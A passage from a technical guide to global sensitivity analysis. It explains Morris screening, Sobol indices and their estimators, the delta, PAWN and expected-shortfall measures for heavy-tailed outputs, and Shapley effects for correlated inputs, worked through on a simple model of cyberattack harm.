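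More trajectories don't help if the ranges are arbitrary. In the energy study, the team assumed a range such as ±5% for any parameter whose uncertainty they could not find in the literature. Published estimates of leakage from gas production run from under 1% to 20%. An input with a range of ±5% will usually score far below one with a range that wide, so its low score may only mean that nobody has studied it. An analyst can check by widening the assumed ranges, say to ±50%, and seeing which inputs move up the ranking.

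With heavy-tailed inputs, the scores also depend on where the analyst cuts off the tails. If the grid for example one runs from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile instead of from the 5th to the 95th, the score for damage rises from $306 million to about $2.1 billion, and the ratio of that score to the score for actors falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Anyone reporting such scores should state the cutoffs.

Grouping inputs saves runs, since a group counts as one input in r(k + 1), but the effects of inputs in the same group can cancel out. Suppose the analyst groups actors with attempts in example one, and a trajectory starts with 44 actors making 22.8 attempts each. If the next step raises actors to their 65th percentile (121) and lowers attempts to their 35th (8.2), the total is still about 1,000 attempts and the group's elementary effect is almost zero. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because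 the cancellation happens inside a single run. Campolongo and colleagues found a milder problem when they tested three groups that each mixed important and unimportant inputs. The method correctly showed that the groups were of similar importance, but it ranked the second most important group last. A group is worth splitting up if its effects are large in some trajectories and close to zero in others.

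Failed runs can also bias the scores. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse Physiology Engine* (2026) applies Morris's method to a simulator of the human body, with seven inputs and 20 trajectories, or 160 runs, for each set of conditions. The analysis drops an elementary effect if either of the two runs used to compute it fails the quality checks. This keeps faulty outputs out of the averages, but if the simulator tends to fail where an input has its strongest effects, the remaining effects will understate that input's importance. Analysts should report how many effects they dropped for each input, and at which levels.

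## Dividing the variance among inputs: Sobol indices

Sobol indices give each input a share of the output's variance, which screening scores can't do. The method first splits the model into a constant, a part for each input alone and a part for each combination of inputs.

### Splitting a model into parts

The grid of attacks and damage from the previous section is small enough to split by hand. Harm is the number of attacks (10, 20, 30 or 40, equally likely) times the damage per attack ($1, $2, $3 or $4 million, equally likely). The constant is the average harm, which is 25 × $2.5 million, or $62.5 million. If there are 40 attacks, average harm rises to $100 million, so the part for attacks is +$37.5 million. Average harm is also $100 million if damage is $4 million per attack, so the part for damage is the same. The constant and these two parts add up to $137.5 million, but 40 attacks at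 $4 million each do $160 million of harm. The remaining $22.5 million is the interaction.

For any model with output Y and inputs X₁ to Xₖ, the split is:

Y = f₀ + (all the fᵢ) + (all the fᵢⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ

f₀ = E[Y]

fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when input i is fixed at a given value and the other inputs vary. The part for a larger combination of inputs is the average output given those inputs, minus every smaller part.

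Each part averages to zero over any of its own inputs. If the inputs are independent, the parts are therefore uncorrelated with one another. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* gets from here to the variance in a few lines of algebra: square both sides, subtract f₀² and take the average. The cross-products vanish, which leaves

V(Y) = (all the Vᵢ) + (all the Vᵢⱼ) + … + V₁₂…ₖ

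where each V is the variance of one part. In the small example, attacks and damage each account for 45% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the other 9%.

### Learning one input, or all but one

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that belongs to its own part:

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ V(Y)

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a paper on their software for calculating Sobol indices, explain the first-order index with a scatter plot of the output against one input. They divide the plot into narrow vertical strips and mark the mean output in each. The more the means vary across strips, the higher the index.

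The total variance equals V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) plus E[V(Y | Xᵢ)], and the second term is the variance that would remain, on average, once the analyst knew input i. So Sᵢ is also the fraction of the variance that the analyst can expect to remove through research that reveals input i and nothing else. Factor prioritisation ranks inputs by this fraction.

A full split has 2ᵏ − 1 parts besides the constant, which is 15 for example one and 1,023 for a model with ten inputs. To avoid estimating them all, Homma and Saltelli proposed the total-order index in 1996. It adds up every part that involves input i, and it equals

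Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs but Xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except i. In the small example it is 0.55 for both attacks and damage, because each gets its own 45% and all of the shared 9%.

An input can have a first-order index of zero and still matter. In the previous section's example of a security tool that may raise or lower losses, average harm is zero however many organisations adopt the tool, so learning only the number of adopters removes none of the variance and its first-order index is 0. Its total-order index is 0.17, because the number of adopters determines how large the gain or loss will be. Analysts therefore use the first-order index to choose which inputs to study and the total-order index to choose which to fix at a single value. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) also describes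 these two uses.

### Example one in full

For a model that multiplies its inputs, Cousin, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering*, give every part in closed form. The indices then depend only on each input's variance divided by the square of its mean. Call this ratio c. For a lognormal input, c = e^(σ²) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The calculation for harm in dollars is:

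V(harm) ÷ (mean harm)² = 1.284 × 1.284 × 1.174 × 9.488 − 1 = 17.36

Sᵢ = cᵢ ÷ 17.36

Tᵢ = cᵢ × (the product of 1 + c for the other inputs) ÷ 17.36

| Input | c | First-order index, dollars | Total-order index, dollars | Either index, log harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 8.488 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Actors | 0.284 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Attempts per actor | 0.284 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
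| Chance of success | 0.174 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 0.53 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices sum to about 0.53, so interactions make up the other 47% of the variance. The largest are damage with actors and damage with attempts, at 14% each, followed by damage with the chance of success, at 8%. Interactions that don't involve damage add up to about 1%.

Learning the damage per success would remove 49% of the variance on average. Learning the other three inputs but not damage would still leave 95% of it on average. On the log scale there are no interactions, so both indices equal the variance share from earlier sections, as *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices* (2016) shows for sums of independent normal terms.

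The 49% is an average over very different cases. If damage turns out to be at or below its median of $1 million, learning it removes more than 99% of the variance. But there is a 4% chance that damage is above about $13 million, in which case learning it increases the variance, because the attacks remain uncertain and each one would do so much harm.

### Reading a published ranking

A report on example one could correctly attribute 49%, 77% or 95% of the variance to damage, so a reader needs to know which index was used, and whether the output was in dollars or logarithms, before quoting the figure. Damage ranks first in all three columns, but it exceeds actors by a factor of 30 on the first-order index in dollars, 9 on the log scale and 4 on the total-order index in dollars. In other models even the ranking can change, as it did earlier when we added a rare attack tool to the example.

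In example one, the first-order index of damage in dollars could never exceed 0.52, however uncertain damage became, because the other three factors, which are also uncertain, multiply it. A first-order index near one half therefore also doesn't mean that half of the variance comes from the other inputs alone.

Total-order indices count each interaction once for every input involved. In example one they sum to 1.57, so a pie chart is the wrong way to show them.

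The most serious mistake is to fix inputs because their first-order indices are low. The first-order indices for actors, attempts and the chance of success sum to about 4%, but fixing all three at their means would remove 51% of the variance.

Puy and colleagues give a stronger example in a simple model of population growth with three inputs: the growth rate, the initial population and the maximum population the environment can support. The growth rate has a first-order index of 0.03 and a total-order index of 0.76. Its interaction with the initial population alone explains 67% of the variance. When the first-order indices sum to much less than 1, as they do here (0.26), a ranking based on them ignores the source of most of the variance.

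Taking the logarithm of an output often makes its Sobol indices easier to interpret, but not always. In *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, a log scale reduced the interactions until the total-order indices almost equalled the first-order ones. For another output, the log scale made the error bars so wide that they overlapped and no conclusion could be drawn. According to the study, results for a transformed output also cannot always be converted back to the original one.

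### Estimating the indices by sampling

Most models have no closed form, so analysts estimate the indices by running the model on a structured random sample:

1. Draw N random combinations of the k inputs and store them as the rows of a matrix, A.
2. Draw another N combinations independently and store them as matrix B.
3. For each input i, make a mixed matrix by copying A and replacing its column for input i with the column from B.
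4. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed matrices.
5. Compare the outputs row by row.

One row of example one gives these six runs:

| Row | Actors | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 8 | 1.5% | $3 million | $46.8 million |
| B | 70 | 12 | 3% | $0.5 million | $12.6 million |
| A with B's actors | 70 | 8 | 1.5% | $3 million | $25.2 million |
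| A with B's attempts | 130 | 12 | 1.5% | $3 million | $70.2 million |
| A with B's chance of success | 130 | 8 | 3% | $3 million | $93.6 million |
| A with B's damage | 130 | 8 | 1.5% | $0.5 million | $7.8 million |

The row from A and the last row differ only in damage, so the gap of $39 million between them is due to damage alone. The row from B and the last row have only damage in common, so the gap of $4.8 million between them is due to everything else. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ by an average squared amount of twice its variance. This leads to a pair of formulas named after the statistician Michiel Jansen:

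Tᵢ = average of (A − mixed)² ÷ 2V(Y)

Sᵢ = 1 − average of (B − mixed)² ÷ 2V(Y)

Each row takes k + 2 runs, so the whole analysis takes N(k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, example one needs 6,000 runs. A model with 10,000 inputs would need about ten million.

Jansen's formulas are a sound default. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight ways of estimating the total-order index on randomly generated models with 3 to 100 inputs. They also randomly varied the input distributions, the sampling method and the number of runs to avoid a test setup that favored one formula. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the indices. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) used it for its numerical stability and low variance,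 especially in strongly nonlinear models.

Small first-order indices are harder to estimate. A common older formula subtracts one large number from another of nearly the same size, so rounding and sampling errors can be larger than the result. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, compared six estimators and found that the older formula was best for indices above 0.4 but did badly on small ones. A formula by the statistician Art Owen was best for indices below 0.1. In example one, the index for damage is above 0.4 and those for the other three inputs are below 0.1, so neither formula suits all four. Zhang and Chen recommend a new estimator for analysts who don't know the sizes in advance, because it performed well across the whole range.

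The sampling method also matters. Quasi-random sequences spread points more evenly than ordinary random numbers, and *sensobol* uses them by default because they are the safest choice for an unfamiliar model. Ordinary random numbers may do better when the model has important interactions among many inputs.

Free software can do all of these steps, but few analysts use it. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) searched the literature on real options, a way of valuing investments that a company can delay or change. Fewer than 1% of the papers mentioned global sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords.

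### Error bars and signs of a bad estimate

Analysts usually put error bars on an index by bootstrapping. They draw N rows at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, keep the k + 2 outputs of each row together, and recalculate the index. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. No further model runs are needed. *Dominant ionic currents in rabbit ventricular action potential dynamics* (2025), a study of heart cells, is a typical recent example. It uses a quasi-random sample, Jansen's formula and 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

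Analysts should also check that the indices have stopped changing as N grows. *Emulator-based global sensitivity analysis for flow-like landslide run-out models* (2020) raised N from 200 to 10,000 for a model with three inputs. The indices settled only above about 4,000, and the intervals stopped narrowing at about 6,000, which required 30,000 runs.

Analysts can also check for numerical error by calculating the index of a dummy input that has no effect on the model. Its true index is zero, so any other result is error. On a standard test function with eight inputs and 10,240 runs, the *sensobol* software gave the third input a total-order index of 0.035, with an interval of 0.030 to 0.039. The interval excluded zero, but the dummy's index was higher, so the input's apparent influence was no larger than the method's error.

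Several results are impossible for the true indices of a model with independent inputs, and each is a sign of a bad estimate:

- A negative index. A slightly negative value for an unimportant input is ordinary noise, but a large one means that the sample is too small or has a fault. In a model of coolant flow for nuclear safety, *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) traced negative or nearly negative intervals for two inputs to chance correlations in the sample.
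- A first-order index above the total-order index of the same input.
- First-order indices that sum to more than 1, or total-order indices that sum to less than 1. With many inputs, small errors add up. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, show a model with 1,000 inputs, nearly all of them negligible, whose estimated first-order indices sum to far more than 1.

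An estimate can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. In example one, estimating the variance of log harm with a standard error of 10% takes about 200 ordinary random draws. Estimating the variance of harm in dollars equally well takes about 13 million, because that variance depends so heavily on a few enormous results. The bootstrap is little help in detecting this problem, since it only resamples the existing draws. If the sample contains none of the enormous results, the interval will be too narrow and in the wrong place.

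### Cheaper routes

The oldest shortcut is the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST), which dates from 1973. The analyst makes each input oscillate at its own frequency along a single path through the input space. Fourier analysis then shows how much of the output's variance occurs at each input's frequency and its multiples. The original version gave only first-order indices, and a later extension added total-order ones. The results depend on the frequencies the analyst assigns. Puy, Becker and colleagues think other methods have mostly superseded FAST.

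The most common shortcut now is a surrogate model (also called an emulator or metamodel), a fast statistical approximation that the analyst fits to a limited number of runs of the original model and can then run millions of times. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* compares the options on a ten-input model of how materials deform under load. Indices from a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs matched those from FAST with two million. With about 1,000 runs, FAST was unreliable and the matrix method had wide error bars. FAST needed tens of thousands of runs to do better than the surrogate. These results come from one model, but the reduction in runs is large enough to make a surrogate the first thing to try when each run takes a lot of computing time.

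Polynomial chaos is a type of surrogate that makes the indices especially easy to find. It writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distributions. Each polynomial involves particular inputs, so its squared weight, suitably scaled, is a contribution to the variance from those inputs. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, explain how to calculate both indices directly from the weights, with no further sampling. Log harm in example one is already in this form:

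log harm = log($20 million) + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.4z₃ + 1.5z₄

Each z is a standard normal variable, so the squared weights are the variances behind the shares of log harm given earlier.

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that passes through or near the known runs and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions elsewhere. Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, use that uncertainty to compute confidence intervals for the indices. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* suggests Gaussian processes when the analyst can run the model 10 to 100 times per input, and surrogates based on regression trees or splines for 100 to 1,000 runs per input.

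A surrogate's errors carry over into the indices, and running the surrogate more times doesn't reduce them. An analyst should therefore test it on model runs that weren't used to fit it. Fitting the surrogate on a different scale, such as the logarithm of the output, can reduce the errors. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) fitted one surrogate to a groundwater model's output and another to the output's logarithm. The surrogate for the output understated its standard deviation by 4.7%, and the one for the logarithm by 2.6%.

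Sometimes the analyst has only old runs, such as an ordinary Monte Carlo sample that someone else produced. To estimate an input's first-order index from these, the analyst can sort the runs by that input, divide them into bins and find the variance of the output within each bin. The average of these variances, divided by the total variance, is roughly the share of the variance that would remain after learning the input, and subtracting it from one gives the index. The same N runs serve for every input, however many there are. But Portone and colleagues found that the usual bins, which have equal numbers of runs, can produce a large bias even in large samples.

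In example one, with 30 equal bins, the estimated first-order index of damage in dollars is about 0.24 instead of 0.49, even with unlimited runs. The top bin contains every value above $16 million, and the method treats all the variation in harm within that bin as if it came from other inputs. On the log scale, the same bins lower the index of damage by only about 1% of its value.

Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid bins by comparing neighbouring runs. They sort the runs by one input and multiply each output by the next one in the list. Neighbouring runs have nearly the same value of that input and unrelated values of the others, so they can replace the matched rows of B and the mixed matrix. On a six-input test function with 700 runs, the mean squared error was six to nine times lower than with the matrix method. Both this method and binning are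 mainly for first-order indices. According to Portone and colleagues, estimating total-order indices this way takes far more samples, so analysts can use old runs to find the inputs worth studying, but those runs are a poor basis for deciding which to fix.

### What the indices assume

The split of the variance requires independent inputs. If the inputs are correlated, the parts are correlated too, and their variances no longer add up to the total. A later section covers Shapley effects, which handle correlated inputs.

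The indices also depend on the input distributions, as the earlier example of an expert's inflated range showed. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) suggests that the relative importance of inputs may stay much the same even when the values of the indices change. If the standard deviation of log damage in example one were 1 instead of 1.5, the first-order index of actors in dollars would quadruple, from 0.016 to 0.067, but damage would still rank first, at 0.40. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) applied a range of methods to three simulators and found that the rankings generally agreed. The choice of input ranges was particularly critical for every method, so an analyst with limited time may do better to check the ranges than to try another index.

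Finally, Sobol indices are useful only if the variance is worth explaining. In example one, about 88% of the variance of harm in dollars comes from the worst 1% of outcomes, those above roughly $1.1 billion a year. The dollar indices therefore reflect almost entirely what drives those outcomes, not what drives harm in a typical year. If the output's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, the indices are undefined.

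## Ranking inputs when the output has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. Harm in example one has a heavy tail but finite variance. If the tail were somewhat heavier, the variance would be infinite and Sobol indices would be undefined.

### Infinite variance

Suppose the damage per success in example one follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. Keep the median at $1 million and set the exponent to 1.5. With damage in millions of dollars:

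P(damage > x) = 0.5 ÷ x^1.5, for x above 0.63

The mean is about $1.9 million. The variance depends on the average of damage squared, and losses between the minimum and some level M contribute this much to that average:

∫ x² × 0.75x^(−2.5) dx = 1.5 × (√M − 0.79)

This grows without limit as M rises, so the variance is infinite. The same is true of any Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less.

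The variance of harm is then infinite too, so the first-order index of damage is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Software will still print a number, because any finite sample has a finite variance. But the sample variance keeps growing with the number of draws, since the largest draw of damage is typically around $60 million in a sample of 1,000 and around $6 billion in a sample of a million. The sum of the squared draws averages only about four times the largest square, however many draws there are. The estimated index therefore depends heavily on the values of the other inputs that accompany a few huge draws of damage, and it shifts whenever a longer simulation produces a new largest draw.

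Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, demonstrated the problem on a two-input model whose output follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance. When they increased the number of runs from 512 to 65,536, the numerical problems with the variance-based estimates got worse.

Assuming that real losses have an upper limit makes the variance finite, but the indices then depend on that limit. The first-order index of actors is about 0.8% if the limit is $1 billion and about 0.08% if it is $100 billion, even though the chance of damage exceeding $1 billion is only 1 in 63,000.

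### The delta index

Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed comparing whole distributions instead of variances. Draw the density curve of the output, then draw it again as it would be if the analyst knew the value of one input. The delta index of that input is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the values the input might take:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

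In example one, with its original lognormal damage, suppose the damage turns out to be exactly $1 million. The probability that annual harm lies between $6.5 million and $62 million rises from 49% to 83%, and every outcome outside that range becomes less likely. Half the area between the probability density curves for annual harm before and after damage is known equals that rise, 0.34. If damage is instead $11.8 million, its 95th percentile, the probability of harm between $73 million and $3.2 billion rises from 22% to 92%, and half the area is 0.70. Averaged over all values of damage, half the area is 0.48.

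Half the area equals the largest change in the probability of any event, as Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) explain in *Global sensitivity measures from given data*. Delta therefore lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the output is independent of the input, and 1 for all the inputs together, because knowing them all fixes the output.

Taking the logarithm of harm doesn't change delta, because "harm exceeds $100 million" and "log harm exceeds the log of $100 million" are the same event with the same probability. Sobol indices can change, because they depend on squared distances from a mean, which logarithms alter. Raising the cap on Pareto damage from $1 billion to $100 billion also has almost no effect on delta, changing it by less than 0.0001 for every input.

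Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2011), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, derived an exact formula for products of lognormal inputs. It gives these values for example one:

| Input | Delta, either scale | First-order index, dollars | First-order index, log harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Actors | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Attempts per actor | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
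| Chance of success | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The order is the same in every column, but damage scores about 5 times as high as actors on delta, 9 times on the log scale and 30 times in dollars. For a minor input, delta is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the input's logarithm, whereas the log-scale index is proportional to the variance, so minor inputs look more important on delta.

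Analysts have since computed delta for models of nuclear plants, chemical systems, investment projects and lunar missions. In some models, it orders the top inputs differently from variance. Borgonovo applied it to a fault tree with seven uncertain inputs. The input that ranked first on variance came third on delta, while both methods put the same four inputs at the bottom. The top three deltas were 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, from samples of 1,000, so sampling error could account for their order. The agreement about the unimportant inputs is more reliable, and Borgonovo (2006) had reported the same pattern in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*.

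### Estimating delta from existing runs

Delta needs no special sampling plan. Plischke and colleagues estimate it from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample:

1. Sort the runs by one input and divide them into equal bins, as when estimating a first-order index from old runs.
2. Estimate the density of the output from all the runs, using a kernel smoother, which replaces each result with a small bump and adds the bumps up.
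3. Do the same for the runs in each bin.
4. Take half the area between each bin's curve and the overall curve, and average over the bins.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it depends on the choice of bins and smoothing. Bins that are too wide mix different values of the input and lower the estimate. With only two bins, the delta of damage in example one is 0.34 instead of 0.48, even with unlimited runs. Bins with few runs raise the estimate, because random differences between curves always count as positive area. On a standard test function with 8,192 runs, Plischke and colleagues got a delta of 0.06 for a dummy input, against 0.16 for a real one. They suggest either counting a bin's area as zero unless it passes a significance test, with the threshold set so that the dummy fails, or resampling the runs to estimate the bias and subtracting it.

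Smoothing is hardest when the output spans many orders of magnitude, because bumps wide enough to cover the gaps between extreme results blur the rest of the curve. If the output is always positive, the analyst can smooth its logarithm, since taking the logarithm doesn't change delta. Plischke and Borgonovo avoid kernel smoothing by working with the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the output is at or below each value. Their method worked on the Cauchy model, where kernel smoothing failed. They used at most 32 bins with at least 64 runs in each, and warn that the choice of bins matters most below about 2,000 runs.

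PAWN, named after its inventors Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener, also uses cumulative distributions. It measures the largest vertical gap between the output's cumulative curve across all runs and its curve for runs in which the input falls in a given interval. The analyst then takes the mean, median or maximum of the gaps across intervals. With very narrow intervals and the mean, damage scores about 0.43 in example one and actors about 0.10. The original method required its own sampling plan, but Pianosi and Wagener (2018), in *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis from a generic input-output sample*, extended it to any existing set of runs.

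PAWN doesn't use density curves, but it still divides each input's range into intervals, ten by default in the free software package SALib. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2020) varied the number of runs, the sampling, the number of intervals and the summary statistic, and found that these choices interact in ways that are hard to control. Even with the best settings, PAWN might fail to distinguish an input that matters through interactions from one that doesn't matter at all. An analyst using PAWN should therefore include a dummy input and try several numbers of intervals.

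### Are delta indices too hard to interpret?

A first-order index of 0.49 means that learning the input would remove 49% of the variance on average. A delta of 0.48 is harder to interpret. It means that learning the damage changes the probability of some event by 48 percentage points on average, but the event is different for each value of damage and may not be one the decision-maker cares about. A delta can't be converted into dollars or into a probability of exceeding a particular limit.

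Critics also object that deltas don't sum to one. In example one they sum to 0.76. For a model that simply adds equally uncertain normal inputs, Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola's results give totals of 0.61 for two inputs, 1.07 for ten and 3.2 for a hundred. None of these models has interactions, so the total can't be used to tell whether inputs interact. In the original paper, Borgonovo interpreted a total close to 1 as a sign that the inputs had separable effects, but the later results make that interpretation hard to defend.

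This matters little for ranking, and the Sobol indices for example one, computed in dollars, don't sum to one either. The objection is much stronger when someone wants to divide the uncertainty into percentages, for example to report how much comes from each team's assumptions, because delta can't do that.

### Measures aimed at the tail

A more serious limitation of delta for risk analysis is that a rare event can never score highly. If an input is whether an event of probability p happens, its delta is at most 2p(1 − p). In the earlier variant of example one, there is a 1% chance that attackers obtain a tool that multiplies the year's harm by 100. That possibility raises mean harm from $86 million to $171 million, but its delta is only 0.016, the lowest of the five inputs. Delta avoids the problems of variance by weighting outcomes by their probability and ignoring their size.

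Someone worried about extremes needs a measure of the tail, such as a high percentile or the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst outcomes (the worst 5%, for example). In example one, the 95th percentile is $331 million and the expected shortfall beyond it is about $900 million. The possibility of the attack tool raises that expected shortfall to about $2.5 billion.

Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, calculate how fast such a measure changes when an input changes slightly. For a 5% expected shortfall and a proportional change in input i, the sensitivity is:

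E[ Xᵢ × (∂Y ÷ ∂Xᵢ) | Y is among the worst 5% of outcomes ]

In a product, Xᵢ × (∂Y ÷ ∂Xᵢ) is just Y, so the four inputs of example one tie, as they did under elasticity. Tsanakas and Millossovich therefore split the sensitivity into one part due to the input's mean and another due to its deviations from the mean. The second part shows roughly how much the tail measure would fall if every value of the input moved slightly closer to its mean. For a 1% reduction in the deviations, the results are:

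| Input | Fall in the 95th percentile | Fall in 5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 0.55% | 0.80% |
| Actors | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| Attempts per actor | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| Chance of success | 0.00% | 0.07% |

If we look only at the 95th percentile, only damage seems to matter. At the 99th percentile, the figure for actors rises to 0.10%. For reasons like this, Tsanakas and Millossovich advise against relying on a single percentile and suggest plotting the sensitivity at every percentile.

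The paper's example is an insurer with two lines of business, an inflation factor that multiplies all claims, and a reinsurer that may default. Claims on the first line average 153 and vary a lot, while claims on the second average 200 and vary little. Total losses are more sensitive to the second line at low percentiles, but more sensitive to the first above about the 90th percentile. The reinsurer's default has the smallest overall sensitivity for the 5% expected shortfall, but it ranks second on the deviation part alone, ahead of inflation and the second line.

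Calculating these sensitivities requires the slope of the model at each run. If the model's formula isn't available, the analyst has to estimate the slopes from the runs, which is hardest in the tail, where runs are sparse. Tsanakas and Millossovich excluded the 30 highest of their 20,000 losses from this estimation because the method can fail there. In a model with Pareto damage, the few highest runs could account for much of the expected shortfall.

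### Choosing a measure

For a decision about average harm, such as how much to spend on reducing expected losses, the relevant measure is how far learning an input's value would move expected harm. The first-order Sobol index, computed on harm in dollars, captures this because its numerator is the variance of those movements. It works well if the variance is finite and the estimate settles as runs are added. Otherwise, the average absolute size of the movements is safer, since it is finite whenever expected harm is. In example one, learning the damage would move expected harm by $94 million on average, learning the actors or attempts by $34 million, and learning the chance of success by $27 million.

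For a decision about extremes, such as how much capital an insurer should hold, the sensitivity of expected shortfall at two or three levels is more relevant than Sobol indices or delta. Rare events need a separate check, in which the analyst removes each one from the model and recalculates the shortfall. If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, as with a Pareto exponent of 1 or less, expected shortfall is also infinite, and the analyst has to use percentiles or the probability of exceeding a stated limit.

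Delta is most useful when nobody has decided which outcomes matter, or when analysts disagree about whether to work in dollars or logarithms. Plischke and Borgonovo recommend calculating several measures together, partly because heavy tails affect some estimates more than others. Once the model has been run, most of these measures take little extra computation.

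## Ranking inputs that are correlated: Shapley effects

The inputs of a risk model are often correlated, sometimes because they share a cause. If attackers turn out to be more skilled than expected, they will probably succeed more often and do more damage each time. Inputs can also be correlated because their estimates come from the same source. An expert who is too optimistic about computer security in general will tend to set both the chance of success and the damage too low.

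Suppose the logarithms of these two inputs in example one have a correlation of 0.6, and the analyst already knows the numbers of actors and attempts. Apart from a constant,

log harm = log damage + log success

with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.4. The variance of log harm is 1.5² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 3.13. Without the correlation it would be 2.41. The correlation raises the ratio of the 95th percentile of harm to the 5th from about 165 to about 337.

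### What correlation does to Sobol indices

If log damage is one standard deviation above its mean, log success is on average 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 above its own mean, so expected log harm rises by 1.74 instead of 1.5. By the same reasoning, one standard deviation of log success raises expected log harm by 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3. The first-order indices are therefore:

S(damage) = 1.74² ÷ 3.13 = 0.97

S(success) = 1.3² ÷ 3.13 = 0.54

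Learning either input removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of the other and leaves 64%. This gives the total-order indices:

T(damage) = 0.64 × 2.25 ÷ 3.13 = 0.46

T(success) = 0.64 × 0.16 ÷ 3.13 = 0.03

The first-order indices sum to 1.51 and the total-order indices to 0.49, so they are no longer shares of a total. Each index still has its literal meaning. Learning the chance of success would remove 54% of the variance on average, because it is also evidence about damage. With independent inputs, a first-order index above the total-order index for the same input indicates a bad estimate, but here it is correct.

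The usual sampling method also fails because it copies the damage column from one sample into another, which breaks the link between damage and success. In this example, it would give damage a total-order index of 0.72 instead of 0.46. The method can create impossible cases too. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, imagine a model of a sea turtle's weight with two inputs, whether the turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs. Copying one of these columns from another sample could produce a male turtle carrying eggs.

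An analyst can avoid the problem by treating damage and success as one group, which is sensible if nobody needs to separate them. Statisticians have also extended the split of the variance to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur point out that an input's importance can then be negative. An input with no effect on the model would score zero and rank above an input that affects the model but has a negative score. The extension also does not apply to correlated normal inputs like the ones in this example.

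### Averaging over the orders of learning

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible joining orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's share of the combined earnings from two games is the sum of their shares in the two.

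In 2014 Art Owen applied the rule to independent inputs, with explained variance as the earnings. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended it to dependent inputs and named the result the Shapley effect. If v(u) is the share of the variance that the analyst removes on average by learning a set of inputs u, then

v(u) = V(E[Y | Xᵤ]) ÷ V(Y)

Shᵢ = average over all orders of [v(input i and those before it) − v(those before it)]

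With two inputs there are only two orders. Whichever input comes first removes its first-order index, and the other removes the rest:

| Order of learning | Removed by damage | Removed by success |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, then success | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Success, then damage | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The Shapley effects sum to one, and none can be negative because learning another input never reduces the explained variance. If damage and success were independent, their shares would be 0.93 and 0.07. The correlation raises success's share, and a perfect correlation would give each input half.

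Shapley effects are also useful for independent inputs, because they divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In example one, with all four inputs independent and harm measured in dollars, they assign 70% of the variance to damage, 11% each to actors and attempts, and 7% to the chance of success. Apart from rounding, these shares add up to the total variance, whereas the total-order indices add up to more because they count each interaction in full for every input involved.

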